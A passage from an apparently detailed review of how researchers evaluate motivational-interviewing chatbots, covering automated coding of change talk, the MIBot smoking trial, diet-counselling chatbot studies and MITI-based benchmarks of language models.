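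The labels came from students, and experts might have coded some utterances differently. AnnoMI offers a partial check because MI experts labelled it. Ali and colleagues ran AutoMISC on 4,817 client turns from AnnoMI and took the most common label in each turn. The program matched the experts 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The experts' kappa with one another on the seven shared transcripts was 0.47, so AutoMISC agrees with an expert about as well as experts agree among themselves. However, the experts' agreement was low, and the two figures come from different transcripts and slightly different versions of kappa.

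The students also agreed poorly with one another on the counselling sessions. Their kappa was 0.39 on three client codes and 0.30 on 17, well short of their target of 0.60. Ali and colleagues blame interruptions, filler words and transcription errors, including some that swapped the speakers. AutoMISC's lower scores on these sessions therefore partly reflect uncertainty about the right answers. Typed conversations avoid most of these problems, which may be one reason the program did better on them.

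None of these tests covers the first step, splitting the transcript into utterances. All the comparisons used GPT-4o's splits, and Ali and colleagues don't report how often a person would have split the transcript in the same places.

### Errors in percent change talk

An evaluator will usually want a total for a conversation or a chatbot, and errors in individual labels might cancel out in that total. To show whether they do, the table uses AutoMISC's published counts to compare percent change talk as coded by people and by the program.

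| Transcripts | Human labels | AutoMISC |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers and a chatbot | 63% | 68% |
| Human counselling | 69% | 78% |
| AnnoMI | 73% | 68% |

AutoMISC's errors go in different directions across the collections and don't cancel out. It gives 68% for both the smokers and AnnoMI, while the human labels for the two are ten points apart. Some of that gap may come from differences between the human coders, since the AnnoMI experts labelled whole turns and the students labelled single thoughts. But no fixed correction, such as subtracting five points from every score, would work for all three collections.

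In transcripts of human counselling, most of AutoMISC's errors came from neutral talk. It labelled 165 client utterances as change talk, but the human coders agreed with only 78 of those labels and had labelled 84 of the other 87 utterances neutral. Clients made so many neutral utterances that even a modest error rate on them produced almost as much false change talk as there was real change talk.

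Noisy labels can still separate very different sessions. AutoMISC's percent change talk alone correctly classified 75% of 258 sessions as high-quality or low-quality counselling, and its share of MI-consistent counsellor behaviour correctly classified 87%. Ali and colleagues also found a modest correlation between the motivation slope and smokers' later confidence about quitting. But two competent chatbots are likely to differ much less than good and bad counselling do, so these results don't show that AutoMISC could rank them.

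### Adding the client's voice

Tone of voice might help code some of the utterances that a text-based program gets wrong. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (Han, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five counselling sessions with college students about alcohol. An audio-language model, which can take sound as input, coded 898 client utterances one at a time. One prompt asked it to consider the words, another the delivery, a third the strength of the evidence for each label, and a fourth how the three labels compared. The model answered each prompt three times, and the most common of the 12 answers became the code.

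With text alone, the method was right 50.7% of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.44. With sound alone it was right 52.6% of the time (0.46), and with both, 54.7% (0.50). Adding sound to text therefore corrected a net total of about 36 of the 898 labels. This small gain may not be entirely due to sound, because the text-only version had to leave out the prompt about delivery and so had fewer votes to combine.

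These scores are far below AutoMISC's 88%, but the two tests are hard to compare. Only 44% of the students' utterances were neutral, so labelling everything neutral would have scored low. Han and colleagues also used a smaller model and gave it each utterance without the surrounding conversation. Their two examples of typical errors suggest that context would help. One student said things were better in freshman year, and the model labelled this change talk, though the remark mentioned no wish to change. Another said that weekday drinking "really messes with my classes", and the model labelled this neutral, though it is a clear reason to cut down.

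A typed conversation has no voice to analyse, so for chatbot evaluation the study is mainly useful as a rough estimate of how much the missing voice matters. If a gain of four percentage points is typical, missing tone causes only a small part of a program's errors.

### Modelling hidden states of motivation

Lim and colleagues tried to describe how a client's motivation changes during a session. They used 40 AnnoMI transcripts, 30 of good interviews and 10 of bad ones. GPT-4o labelled each client turn and rated its strength from −5 to +5, much as Amrhein's coders did. The researchers then fitted a *hidden Markov model* to the ratings. The model assumes that the client is always in one of three states that can't be observed directly: towards change, away from change or undetermined. It uses the sequence of ratings to estimate how likely the client is to move from one state to another.

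In the bad interviews, clients tended to get stuck in the "away" state, while in the good ones they moved between states more freely. For a chatbot evaluation, tracking this movement could be more informative than a total because it would distinguish a user who voices doubts and moves on from one who keeps returning to the same justification.

The finding depends heavily on which language model does the labelling. GPT-4o matched the experts' labels 74% of the time, GPT-4 60%, Llama-3 70B 49% and Gemma 7B 47%. When Lim and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of the same transcripts, the study's main description of bad counselling was reversed. Clients in bad interviews no longer got stuck in the "away" state. They had a 62% chance of moving from it to the middle state and only a 25% chance of staying.

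Lim and colleagues also used the estimated movements to predict whether interviews were good or bad. They report 86% accuracy in their results, but 80% in their abstract. Both figures are probably too high. Single sessions were too short for the method, so the researchers made 30 random groups of seven good sessions and 30 of seven bad ones, and tested each group after training on the rest. There were only ten bad sessions, so any two groups of seven shared at least four. The program had therefore been trained on sessions from every bad group it was tested on. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may slightly inflate performance. When they used three times as many good groups as bad ones, to match the ratio in the original collection, the program identified only 40% of the bad groups.

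Good and bad sessions were also easier to tell apart than they would be in real counselling, because the sessions were demonstration videos. Some had titles like "How NOT to do Motivational Interviewing", and the titles and descriptions determined which sessions counted as bad. AnnoMI has no human ratings of strength, so nobody could measure the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores from −5 to +5. A psychiatrist reviewed the scores and found them plausible, but this is a weaker test than rating the utterances independently.

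### Results from 2026

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well code transcripts more accurately. Studies from 2026 help only a little in estimating the improvement, because several use older or smaller models.

Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, compared GPT-4.1 with two certified coders on 72 counsellor messages from two practice sessions in Spanish. Kappa was 0.91 for giving information and between 0.66 and 0.77 for open questions and affirmations, but zero for complex reflections, which add meaning to what the client said. These results support using GPT-4.1 for the more obvious counsellor codes in Spanish. The researchers did not code client talk, which came from a chatbot playing an adolescent, so the study does not show whether GPT-4.1 can code change talk.

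In *LiFT*, Iqra Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues (2026) tested small models that anyone can download, using AnnoMI's three client labels. OLMo 7B had a macro F1 of 0.21 with no examples in its prompt and 0.45 with three. Additional training on AnnoMI and two other datasets raised the first score to 0.34 but left the second at 0.45. Labelling every AnnoMI turn neutral would score about 0.28, so without examples or additional training, the model did worse than a program that ignores the text. Small models can still be useful. In the AutoMISC tests, Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, reached 81% accuracy on the smokers' coarse labels while running on a laptop. It took about 16 seconds per utterance, but running it locally avoided sending private conversations to an outside company.

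In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label what simulated smokers said. They warn that automated labels can be inaccurate and do not replace expert coding.

Better models will still need checking, partly because the human labels limit what a test can show. When people agree as poorly as the students did on human counselling, even an ideal coder would often differ from the reference labels. A score well below 100% could mean that the program is wrong, the people are wrong, or the utterances are ambiguous. To tell these apart, experts would have to review the disagreements without knowing which label came from the program.

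### How coding errors distort comparisons

Suppose a program catches 90% of change talk and mislabels 15% of sustain talk as change talk. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore neutral talk and assume that any change talk the program misses counts as sustain talk. The share of change talk that the program reports is then:

measured share = 0.90 × true share + 0.15 × (1 − true share)

If change talk makes up 60% of what one chatbot's users say about changing, the program's estimate is 0.54 + 0.06, or 60%. If the true share for another chatbot's users is 40%, the estimate is 0.36 + 0.09, or 45%. The first estimate is right only because the two kinds of error balance at that level. The estimated gap between the chatbots is therefore 15 points instead of 20. An evaluator would still rank them correctly but might miss a smaller difference.

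Errors do more damage if they differ between the chatbots. Suppose the true share is 50% for both, but the program mislabels 15% of sustain talk from one chatbot's users and 25% from the other's. It will report 52.5% for the first and 57.5% for the second. The second chatbot appears to bring out more change talk, although its users are no more inclined to change. Collecting more conversations only makes the false difference look more certain.

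Error rates are likely to differ between chatbots. One chatbot may ask open questions and get full sentences in reply, while another makes long arguments and gets "yeah, I guess". The program's context window also includes the chatbot's own words, so if a chatbot has just made a strong case for quitting, the program may be more likely to treat a vague answer as agreement. Randomly assigning users to chatbots would not prevent this, because the difference arises after assignment, from how the chatbots talk.

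Neutral talk can create a false difference between two chatbots even when AutoMISC's error rates are the same for both. In the smokers' sessions, AutoMISC labelled 8% of neutral utterances as change talk and 2.4% as sustain talk. Suppose each chatbot's users produce ten statements for change and ten against, so the true percentage is 50% for both. With the error rates from those sessions, the measured percentage would be about 57% for the first chatbot if its users also produced 20 neutral utterances, and about 67% for the second if its users produced 200. General-purpose chatbots differ widely in how much they encourage people to go off topic, so this could easily affect a real comparison.

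An evaluator therefore has to measure the program's error rates separately for each chatbot. This means having trained people label a random sample of user messages from each one, including messages that the program called neutral, without knowing which chatbot the user was talking to. In the simple example, the evaluator could then correct the result:

true share = (measured share − mislabelling rate) ÷ (catch rate − mislabelling rate)

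For the first chatbot this gives (0.525 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15), and for the second (0.575 − 0.25) ÷ (0.90 − 0.25). Both equal 50%, so the false difference disappears. Any mistake in the error rates carries into the corrected figures, and dividing by a number below one magnifies it. People would need to label about 250 instances of sustain talk from each chatbot's users to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mislabelling rates of 15% and 25%. The AutoMISC reference set for chatbot sessions has 43, all from users of the same chatbot.

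## Chatbots that counsel smokers and people changing their diet

The smokers' conversations in the AutoMISC tests came from a trial of MIBot, a chatbot that tries to move undecided smokers towards quitting. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, asked 106 smokers how confident they were about quitting before they talked to MIBot and again a week later. Researchers could therefore use the trial to test whether what smokers say to a chatbot predicts how confident they feel a week later.

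### How MIBot works

MIBot is OpenAI's GPT-4o with a detailed prompt and no extra training. A team of engineers and MI clinicians began with a short prompt that told the model to use its own knowledge of MI. They tested it on simulated smokers and on colleagues playing smokers, and met every two weeks to fix problems. Early versions wrote too much, made assumptions about how heavily the user smoked, and brought up smoking before building any rapport. The final prompt tells the model to delay planning until the user voices less sustain talk, because pressing people to plan too soon can make them less willing to change.

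Three more copies of GPT-4o monitor the conversation. One checks each reply before the user sees it and has MIBot rewrite anything that might encourage harm, including a suggestion to smoke. Another detects when either side is trying to end the conversation. The third flags users who deliberately steer the conversation away from smoking, so that the researchers can remove them from the data.

Removing such users could bias a comparison of two chatbots. If one chatbot irritates people so much that they change the subject, dropping those people makes that chatbot look better than it is. The analysis should include everyone who started a conversation.

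### What happened to smokers' confidence

Ali and colleagues recruited people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants received £5.50 for the main session and £1 for a follow-up survey. The typical conversation lasted 19 minutes.

Before the conversation, participants filled in the *readiness ruler*, which asks them to rate from 0 to 10 how important quitting is to them, how confident they are that they would succeed and how ready they are to start. To find undecided smokers, the researchers screened 159 people and kept those who rated their confidence at 5 or lower. They also kept three who were confident about quitting but rated its importance much lower. The table shows the average ratings of the 106 participants they kept.

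| Rating | Before | Right after | One week later | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (n.s.) |

Confidence was the main outcome because earlier research had found that it predicted quitting better than the other parts of the ruler. It rose for about 60% of participants. It fell for about 14% according to the paper, but for 20% according to Mahmood's (2025) thesis on the same trial, *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Chatbot*.

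### What else could explain the rise

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much confidence would have risen without MIBot. Some rise was likely anyway, because the researchers selected people with low confidence ratings. Ratings vary from day to day, so such a group will include people who were having an unusually bad day. Their next ratings will tend to be higher, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

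Suppose, using invented figures, that all 159 people had an average confidence of 4.5 and that ratings a week apart correlate at 0.7. A group selected with an average of 2.8 would be expected to average 4.5 − 0.7 × (4.5 − 2.8), or about 3.3, a week later, a rise of half a point without any conversation. Mahmood suggests that this effect, regression to the mean, explains why the three very confident participants lost 1.7 points on average, but it would also raise the ratings of the other 103. Consistent with this, people who started at 0 or 1 gained 2.2 points, more than the 1.5 gained by those who started at 4 or 5.

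Regression to the mean is a less convincing explanation for the jump right after the conversation, because people could probably remember the rating they had given less than an hour earlier. But participants may have wanted to please the researchers. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that paid participants may give the answers they think will get them paid.

Confidence rose by 2.6 points among the 34 participants who had tried to quit in the week before the conversation, and by 1.2 points among the other 72. The first group's confidence might have kept rising without the conversation.

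Confidence rose by 1.3 points among 100 users of an older version of MIBot, which asked scripted questions and generated only the reflections. The comparison is rough, but this was not significantly different from the newer version's 1.7 points. Mahmood takes this to mean that the core techniques of MI may account for most of the gain. We would also expect similar results if most of the gain came from things the two studies shared, such as recruiting people with low confidence and asking them about quitting.

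Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial that compares MIBot with a simpler digital intervention. Adding a group that only fills in the ruler would show how much confidence rises without any intervention.

### MIBot's replies and what smokers said to it

The researchers used an early version of AutoMISC to code the conversations, and ran it on public demonstrations of good and bad human counselling for comparison.

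| Measure | MIBot | Good human sessions | Bad human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent replies | 98% | 92% | 48% |
| Reflections per question | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Percent change talk | 59% | 53% | 23% |

The 98% probably excludes neutral remarks such as greetings, because human coders labelled about one in eight of MIBot's utterances as neutral in the ten conversations they coded. The researchers also counted every question as MI-consistent, whereas MISC counts only open ones. They think this made little difference because neither MIBot nor the good counsellors asked many closed questions.

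Users rated MIBot's empathy on the CARE scale, a ten-question survey that patients use to rate clinicians. MIBot averaged 42 out of 50, compared with 46 for nurses in an earlier study. It received a perfect score from 11% of users, while 48% of the nurses' ratings were perfect. MIBot scored highest on being positive and lowest on making a plan with the user, even though its prompt included detailed guidance on planning. The older version averaged 36, so the new one seemed clearly more empathetic, but it did not produce a clearly larger rise in users' confidence.

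Percent change talk was six points higher with MIBot than in good human sessions, but this is weak evidence that MIBot is better at drawing out change talk. Individual conversations varied so much that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 13 points. The human sessions were also spoken demonstrations, some about alcohol or other drugs, whereas MIBot's users were real smokers who typed. The much lower figure for bad counselling suggests that a chatbot that lectured or confronted smokers would score noticeably lower, though bad demonstrations are probably more extreme than anything a well-prompted chatbot would do.

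### The motivation slope

Percent change talk ignores the order of a smoker's statements. To measure whether the smoker's talk moves towards or away from change during a conversation, Ali and colleagues, in their AutoMISC paper, score each utterance from −2 to +2. Statements of commitment, activation or taking steps towards change score +2, and statements of desire, ability, reason or need to change score +1. The matching kinds of sustain talk score −2 and −1, and neutral talk scores 0. The motivation slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits these scores over the conversation.

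A smoker might say that cigarettes calm them down, then that they can't face the morning without one. They might then ask a neutral question about nicotine patches, and finish by mentioning a worsening cough and a wish to keep up with their son. Calculating the slope involves multiplying each score by its utterance's distance from the middle of the conversation.

| Utterance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
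|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the middle | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Score | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance × score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Distance squared | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The slope is 6 ÷ 10, or +0.6 points per utterance. In the reverse order, the same five utterances give a slope of −0.6. Percent change talk is 50% in both orders.

A smoker who gives reasons to quit throughout a conversation has a slope of zero, and so does one who defends smoking throughout. Evaluators should therefore report percent change talk alongside the slope. The scores also depend on a statement's type, not its strength, so a hesitant commitment and a firm one both score +2.

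The slope also depends on the length of the conversation. If the smoker in the example made two statements of each kind instead of one, the slope per utterance would drop from 0.6 to about 0.29, although their views changed just as much. A chatbot that keeps people talking would therefore tend to get flatter slopes. Measuring position as a percentage of the conversation solves this problem.

Another difficulty is that MIBot's agenda can produce an upward slope. It opens with small talk and asks about plans only once sustain talk has declined, so +2 statements will tend to come near the end. The slope may mean less for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no such agenda.

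### Whether the slope predicted confidence

Among the 106 smokers, those with a steeper upward slope tended to show a larger rise in confidence a week later (r = 0.28, p < 0.005). The correlation for percent change talk was 0.17 and not significant (p = 0.08). Both are Spearman correlations, which compare people's rank order on two measures. Ali and colleagues call the slope superior to the other measures they tested.

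It is too early to conclude that the slope correlates more strongly with confidence change than percent change talk does. With 106 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.45 for the slope and from −0.02 to 0.35 for percent change talk, and these ranges overlap heavily. Even if the slope's correlation is 0.28, it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how people rank on confidence change.

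The researchers tested five measures, including confidence before the conversation and the ratio of reflections to questions. If the measures were independent and none was really linked to the outcome, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. The slope also passes a stricter 1% threshold that allows for five tests, so it is unlikely to be a false positive from running several tests. But the −2 to +2 scale is one of many reasonable ways to score the codes, and a test on new conversations would be more convincing.

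The AutoMISC paper gives a correlation of −0.11 between starting confidence and the change in confidence. Mahmood gives −0.21 for what appears to be the same comparison in the same people, and the difference is unexplained.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that MIBot raised smokers' confidence, because their talk may only have reflected motivation they already had. Low starting confidence could also produce a correlation, since a person who begins by saying "I can't" has more room to improve both in what they say and on the confidence ruler.

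Confidence is also only a proxy for quitting. Smokers rate themselves on the ruler, so the correlation is between two things they say. To learn whether the slope predicts quitting, researchers would need to follow smokers for months and confirm abstinence with a test, such as one for nicotine by-products in saliva.

### The same people with two diet chatbots

The closest precedent for comparing two chatbots by their users' talk is *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025), a study of people with mixed feelings about eating better. Its chatbot, CounselLLM, uses Llama 3 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The prompt describes an MI counsellor and includes excerpts from real counselling sessions. The baseline was the same model with a plain prompt.

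The researchers recruited 26 people, though the reported demographic figures add up to 24. Participants intended to eat better within six months but not within the next 30 days. Each person talked to both chatbots for about ten minutes, in a counterbalanced order, and chose a different dietary concern for each, such as too much sugar or too few vegetables.

This design has a major advantage over the MIBot trial. The same people used both chatbots, so differences in what they said are unlikely to come from differences between the people. Both chatbots also used the same underlying model, so the prompt is the obvious explanation if the coding is sound.

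The researchers divided each conversation into thirds and classified participants' responses as sustain talk, change talk, explicit commitment or neutral. The table gives the totals for all participants. A dash means the paper's text does not state a count.

| Part of conversation | Chatbot | Sustain talk | Change talk | Commitment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Baseline | 11 | – | – | 29 |
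| First third | CounselLLM | 4 | 11 | – | 28 |
| Middle third | Baseline | 19 | 3 | – | 14 |
| Middle third | CounselLLM | – | 24 | 4 | – |
| Last third | Baseline | 20 | – | – | 19 |
| Last third | CounselLLM | 0 | – | 19 | – |

With the baseline, sustain talk increased after the first third. With CounselLLM it vanished by the end, and people made 19 statements of commitment.

The contrast is striking partly because the baseline mostly gave information, which in the sessions with college drinkers led mainly to neutral talk and rarely to sustain talk. The dieters may have been rejecting suggestions, for example by saying they had no time to cook. MI counsellors expect people to respond this way to unwanted advice.

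The coding is hard to assess because Bak and colleagues say that participants' responses were "independently annotated" without saying who annotated them or how well the annotators agreed. The chatbots' styles were so different that anyone reading the transcripts could probably tell which was which, and an annotator who expected CounselLLM to work might have read ambiguous answers more favourably. Hiding the chatbot's messages would reduce this risk, but annotators need some of them to interpret short answers. A workable compromise might be to have one group code the users' messages alone and another code them in context, then check whether the difference between the chatbots appears in both sets of codes.

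The unit of coding also seems to be the whole message. Conversations with the baseline averaged about ten turns, roughly five of them the user's, so the 24 people sent about 120 messages in total. The reported labels for the baseline add up to 115. If each message received one label, the counts leave out part of any reply that contained both change talk and sustain talk.

CounselLLM's questions could account for some of the commitment people expressed. One of its sample replies ends by asking what small step the person could take to make healthy food easier to reach in the morning. People would naturally answer by naming a step, and a coder may count that as a commitment even if the person is only being cooperative. In the Dutch medication study, therapists' questions similarly drew out the kind of talk the questions asked for. The chatbot's effect on what people say is real, but it may not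 last beyond the conversation.

The participants' own ratings offer some support. On a scale from 0 to 10, their intention to change their diet immediately rose after both chatbots, and significantly more after CounselLLM. Their knowledge of healthy eating and their views of its benefits and barriers hardly changed. The researchers did not measure what people ate afterwards. Everyone had used both chatbots by the end of the hour, so it would be difficult to tell which one had affected their diet. Comparing later behaviour would require assigning each person to only one chatbot.

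### Change talk that follows advice

A user may say "I'll try that" in response to a chatbot's suggestion, or may come up with a plan unprompted. *Schema-Guided Response Generation* separates change talk that followed advice from other change talk. Its system, also based on GPT-4o, keeps a structured record of the user's goals, problems, experiences and plans. Before each reply, the system uses this record and examples from professional sessions to choose its next step, such as asking how a past attempt went.

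*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* reports a study of 192 people recruited online, with 24 assigned to each combination of four systems and two topics. Half discussed their diet, and half discussed anything in their daily lives that they wanted to change. Everyone had to send at least 20 messages. The analysis of change talk covers three of the systems, including GPT-4o with sample conversations in its prompt and a system that followed rules a language model had derived from MI transcripts. The table compares these three systems with professional counselling.

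| Counsellor | Change talk per session, diet | After advice, diet | Change talk per session, any topic | After advice, any topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with sample conversations | 1.96 | 78.7% | 3.88 | 82.8% |
| Rules from MI transcripts | 2.42 | 25.9% | 1.96 | 44.7% |
| Schema-guided system | 3.96 | 3.2% | 3.88 | 1.1% |
| Professionals | 21.7 | 1.3% | 31.5 | 1.2% |

When people could choose any topic, the first and third systems each elicited 3.88 utterances of change talk per session. Without the change talk that followed advice, the first system's figure falls to about 0.7, while that of the third, schema-guided system hardly changes.

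The percentages partly reflect how much advice each chatbot gave. About 65% of the first system's sentences advised, informed or confronted the user, compared with 5% for the schema-guided system. The schema-guided system gave so little advice that hardly any change talk could follow it. To test whether advice makes change talk more likely, researchers would have to compare how often change talk follows advice with how often it follows other replies.

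Change talk that doesn't follow advice isn't necessarily spontaneous. About 18% of the schema-guided system's sentences were questions designed to draw out change talk, compared with 1% for the first system. A more informative analysis would at least separate change talk that follows advice, change talk that follows a question inviting it, and change talk that the user brings up unprompted. The same categories would be useful for sustain talk.

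Users preferred advice. Those who talked to the first system reported feeling the most motivated, even though most of their change talk came after it had told them what to do. The researchers interpret this as a sign of overreliance on AI. They cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think for themselves reduced overreliance but led them to rate the system lower.

That interpretation may be right, but the users could also have been right that they needed practical suggestions. The study ended after one conversation, so it can't show whether people who made their own plans were more likely to carry them out than people who accepted the chatbot's.

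## Scoring the model's replies with the clinician scales

All the chatbot trials described so far needed people to talk to the chatbot. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring the model's replies and ignoring what the user says next, much as a supervisor might grade a trainee counsellor. The usual tool for grading counsellors is the MITI, and two of its four overall ratings assess how the counsellor handles change talk and sustain talk.

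### The two ratings

A MITI coder scores the entire conversation on each scale with a whole number from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down. The table paraphrases the levels in the manual by Moyers and colleagues.

| Score | Cultivating change talk | Softening sustain talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows no interest in what the client says in favour of changing | Keeps replying in ways that bring out more, or deeper, arguments for carrying on |
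| 2 | Notices change talk now and then, but often misses chances to encourage it | Usually takes up the client's arguments for carrying on |
| 3 | Often notices change talk, but misses some chances | Favours arguments for carrying on, but sometimes moves away from them |
| 4 | Regularly notices change talk and tries to encourage it | Mostly avoids dwelling on arguments for carrying on |
| 5 | Works hard throughout to deepen and strengthen change talk | Works hard throughout to weaken arguments for carrying on |

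A counsellor who scores 1 for softening sustain talk is deepening the client's case for the status quo, which is the harm an evaluator would look for in a chatbot. Moyers and colleagues give low scores even to clinicians who draw out sustain talk with open questions, reflections and affirmations. But in the MISC, all of these techniques would add to the MI-consistent total.

A clinician who scores 3, the midpoint of the scale for softening sustain talk, still favours the client's arguments against changing. Yet Moyers and colleagues call an average of 3 across the two ratings "fair" and an average of 4 "good". A model that scored 5 for cultivating change talk and 1 for softening sustain talk would count as fair, so an evaluator should report the softening score separately. Both the manual and *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of MI in veterinary practice, note that the cut-offs are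 only expert opinion.

### Two replies to the nightly drinker

The nightly drinker says that they should cut down because of bad liver results, but that drinking is the only thing that gets them to sleep. Suppose the target behaviour is drinking less, and one model replies, "Getting to sleep is hard, and a drink is the one thing that helps. You've earned your rest."

This reply would probably score 1 on both ratings. It ignores the liver results and the wish to cut down. Moyers and colleagues list reinforcing sustain talk that comes alongside change talk as an example of the lowest level of softening. The kind tone wouldn't necessarily earn a high empathy score either, because they define empathy as understanding the client's perspective and distinguish it from warmth and support.

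The MITI's tallies of specific behaviours would miss the problem, because the only MI-inconsistent behaviours they include are confronting the client and persuading without permission. A coder would count the model's first sentence as a reflection and probably give the second no code, since general approval doesn't count as affirmation. The reply would therefore slightly improve the model's ratio of reflections to questions, which is one of the MITI's measures of competence.

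A second model replies, "A drink gets you off to sleep, and your liver results have you thinking about cutting down. What else has ever helped you sleep?" This reply might score 4 on both ratings because it acknowledges both sides, puts the case for change second, and asks about other ways to deal with the sleep problem.

These scores are rough, because Moyers and colleagues designed the ratings for 20-minute segments. For conversations of two to five minutes, they suggest that using only the tallies may be best. This is awkward for anyone testing single replies, since the tallies alone would miss the first model's mistake.

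### Where raters have to use judgement

The second reply could score lower if the model mentioned the liver first and sleep second, because it would then end on sustain talk and invite the user to say more about needing a drink. Moyers and colleagues give a two-sided reflection that ends on change talk as an example of the top level of softening, but they don't specify how much the reverse order should lower the score.

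Raters might also disagree about the question about sleep. One might see it as a step towards drinking less, and another might think it lingers on an obstacle to change. "How bad are the nights when you don't drink?" would be a clearer mistake because, even if it sounds caring, it asks the user to say more about their reasons for drinking.

Counsellors sometimes reflect sustain talk on purpose to build rapport. Moyers and colleagues discuss a training tape in which the counsellor's first 12 responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk, which then increases. They don't think this warrants a low score, because the counsellor softens sustain talk well later and raters are asked to judge the session as a whole. A chatbot user may leave after three messages, so an evaluator might reasonably be less forgiving of a chatbot.

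Raters also give clinicians the benefit of the doubt when the client voices no sustain talk, and Moyers and colleagues accept that this will produce some dubiously high scores. Test conversations should therefore always include some sustain talk. An exercise that gives equal attention to the pros and cons of change gets a low softening score unless the counsellor makes up for it later. A chatbot that answers the drinker with a balanced list of pros and cons would score low for the same reason.

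### Ten language models and a psychiatrist

Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used the MITI to compare ten models with an addiction psychiatrist. The ten were among the leading models in May 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

The researchers wrote the first set of 96 transcripts, about alcohol or tobacco, from training videos and remembered client interactions. A psychiatrist rewrote the therapist's lines to follow MI as closely as possible. The second set came from 34 real sessions with 30 patients at a hospital in Bengaluru, mostly about alcohol or opioids.

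A model wrote its own version of every therapist line, starting near the beginning of each transcript. For each line, it saw the original conversation up to that point, including the human therapist's lines but none of its own earlier replies. The comparison is fair because every model answered the same client lines. However, those lines never changed, so no client responded to anything a model wrote.

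Two raters, the psychiatrist who had rewritten the lines and a clinical psychologist, scored the transcripts without being told who the therapist was. The psychiatrist may have recognised some of her own lines in the first set.

All ten models reached at least fair competence on the overall ratings. The three best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and the freely downloadable Gemma 3 27B, were then tested on the real sessions, where they scored above 4, or "good". Gemini ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts and the human therapist on 7. Complex reflections made up 39% of the therapist's reflections and at least 96% of the models'. The therapist made 1.2 reflections per question, and the models made between 2.8 and 8.7.

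Jha and colleagues warn that the models' lead may be an artefact of the measure. The therapist's typical reply was 7 words, compared with 27 for Gemini and about 45 for the other two models. When one patient said he had avoided alcohol until he graduated and had preferred sports, the therapist just said "Okay." All three models reflected on his choice to focus on sports. A MITI coder gives no code for "okay", but it may have been the better reply if the patient was about to say more.

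Two other psychiatrists tried to tell whether a human or a model had written the therapist's lines in the 96 prepared transcripts. They saw a human, a Gemini and a Gemma version of each, and knew that two thirds were by models. They labelled 57% of Gemini's versions, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human ones as AI. Overall they were right 56% of the time, compared with the 67% they would have scored by always answering "AI". But the human lines in this test were polished and averaged about 20 words. In the real sessions, the difference in length between the human and model lines would probably have shown which were the models'.

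### What the benchmark leaves untested

The raters agreed well on the overall ratings, with intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.90, and gave identical scores about two thirds of the time. However, the 100 transcripts used to check agreement included 15 in which Gemini played a bossy, confrontational counsellor. Adding very bad sessions raises an intraclass correlation because raters easily agree that they are bad.

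In an invented example, the intraclass correlation is 0.50 among 85 good transcripts, and true scores and rating errors each vary by about half a point. Adding 15 transcripts that score three points lower would raise the correlation to 0.85, even though the raters would be no better at telling the good transcripts apart.

The bad counsellor in those 15 transcripts also pushed too hard for change. None of the transcripts was designed to have a counsellor who sided with the client's habit, so the check provides little evidence of whether raters agree on sycophantic replies, which matter most here.

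The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. The prompt for the main test explained change talk and sustain talk, and presented less sustain talk as a sign of success. Gemini was one of the top scorers with this prompt, but it confronted and lectured clients when prompted to do so. The benchmark therefore shows that these models can follow MI when instructed to, but not how they treat a drinker who opens an ordinary chat. To find that out, an evaluator would have to test the chatbot with its normal settings.

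Live conversation may also be harder. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o averaged only 2.5 on the two ratings in 45-minute conversations with actors. That study used a simpler prompt, so the live setting may not be the only reason for the lower score.

### Using a language model as the rater

Rating thousands of replies by hand would be slow, so evaluators will want to automate this too. The Spanish-language study by Cardozo and colleagues is the best recent source on agreement for each code. The table shows kappas for GPT-4.1 and the two human coders.

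| Code | Two people | GPT-4.1 and first person | GPT-4.1 and second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a person on the first three codes, but found none of the three or four complex reflections that each person found. With so few examples, this could partly be due to chance. Confrontation was even rarer. One person found a single case, and the other person and GPT-4.1 found none, so the study can't show whether GPT-4.1 would detect a chatbot confronting its users.

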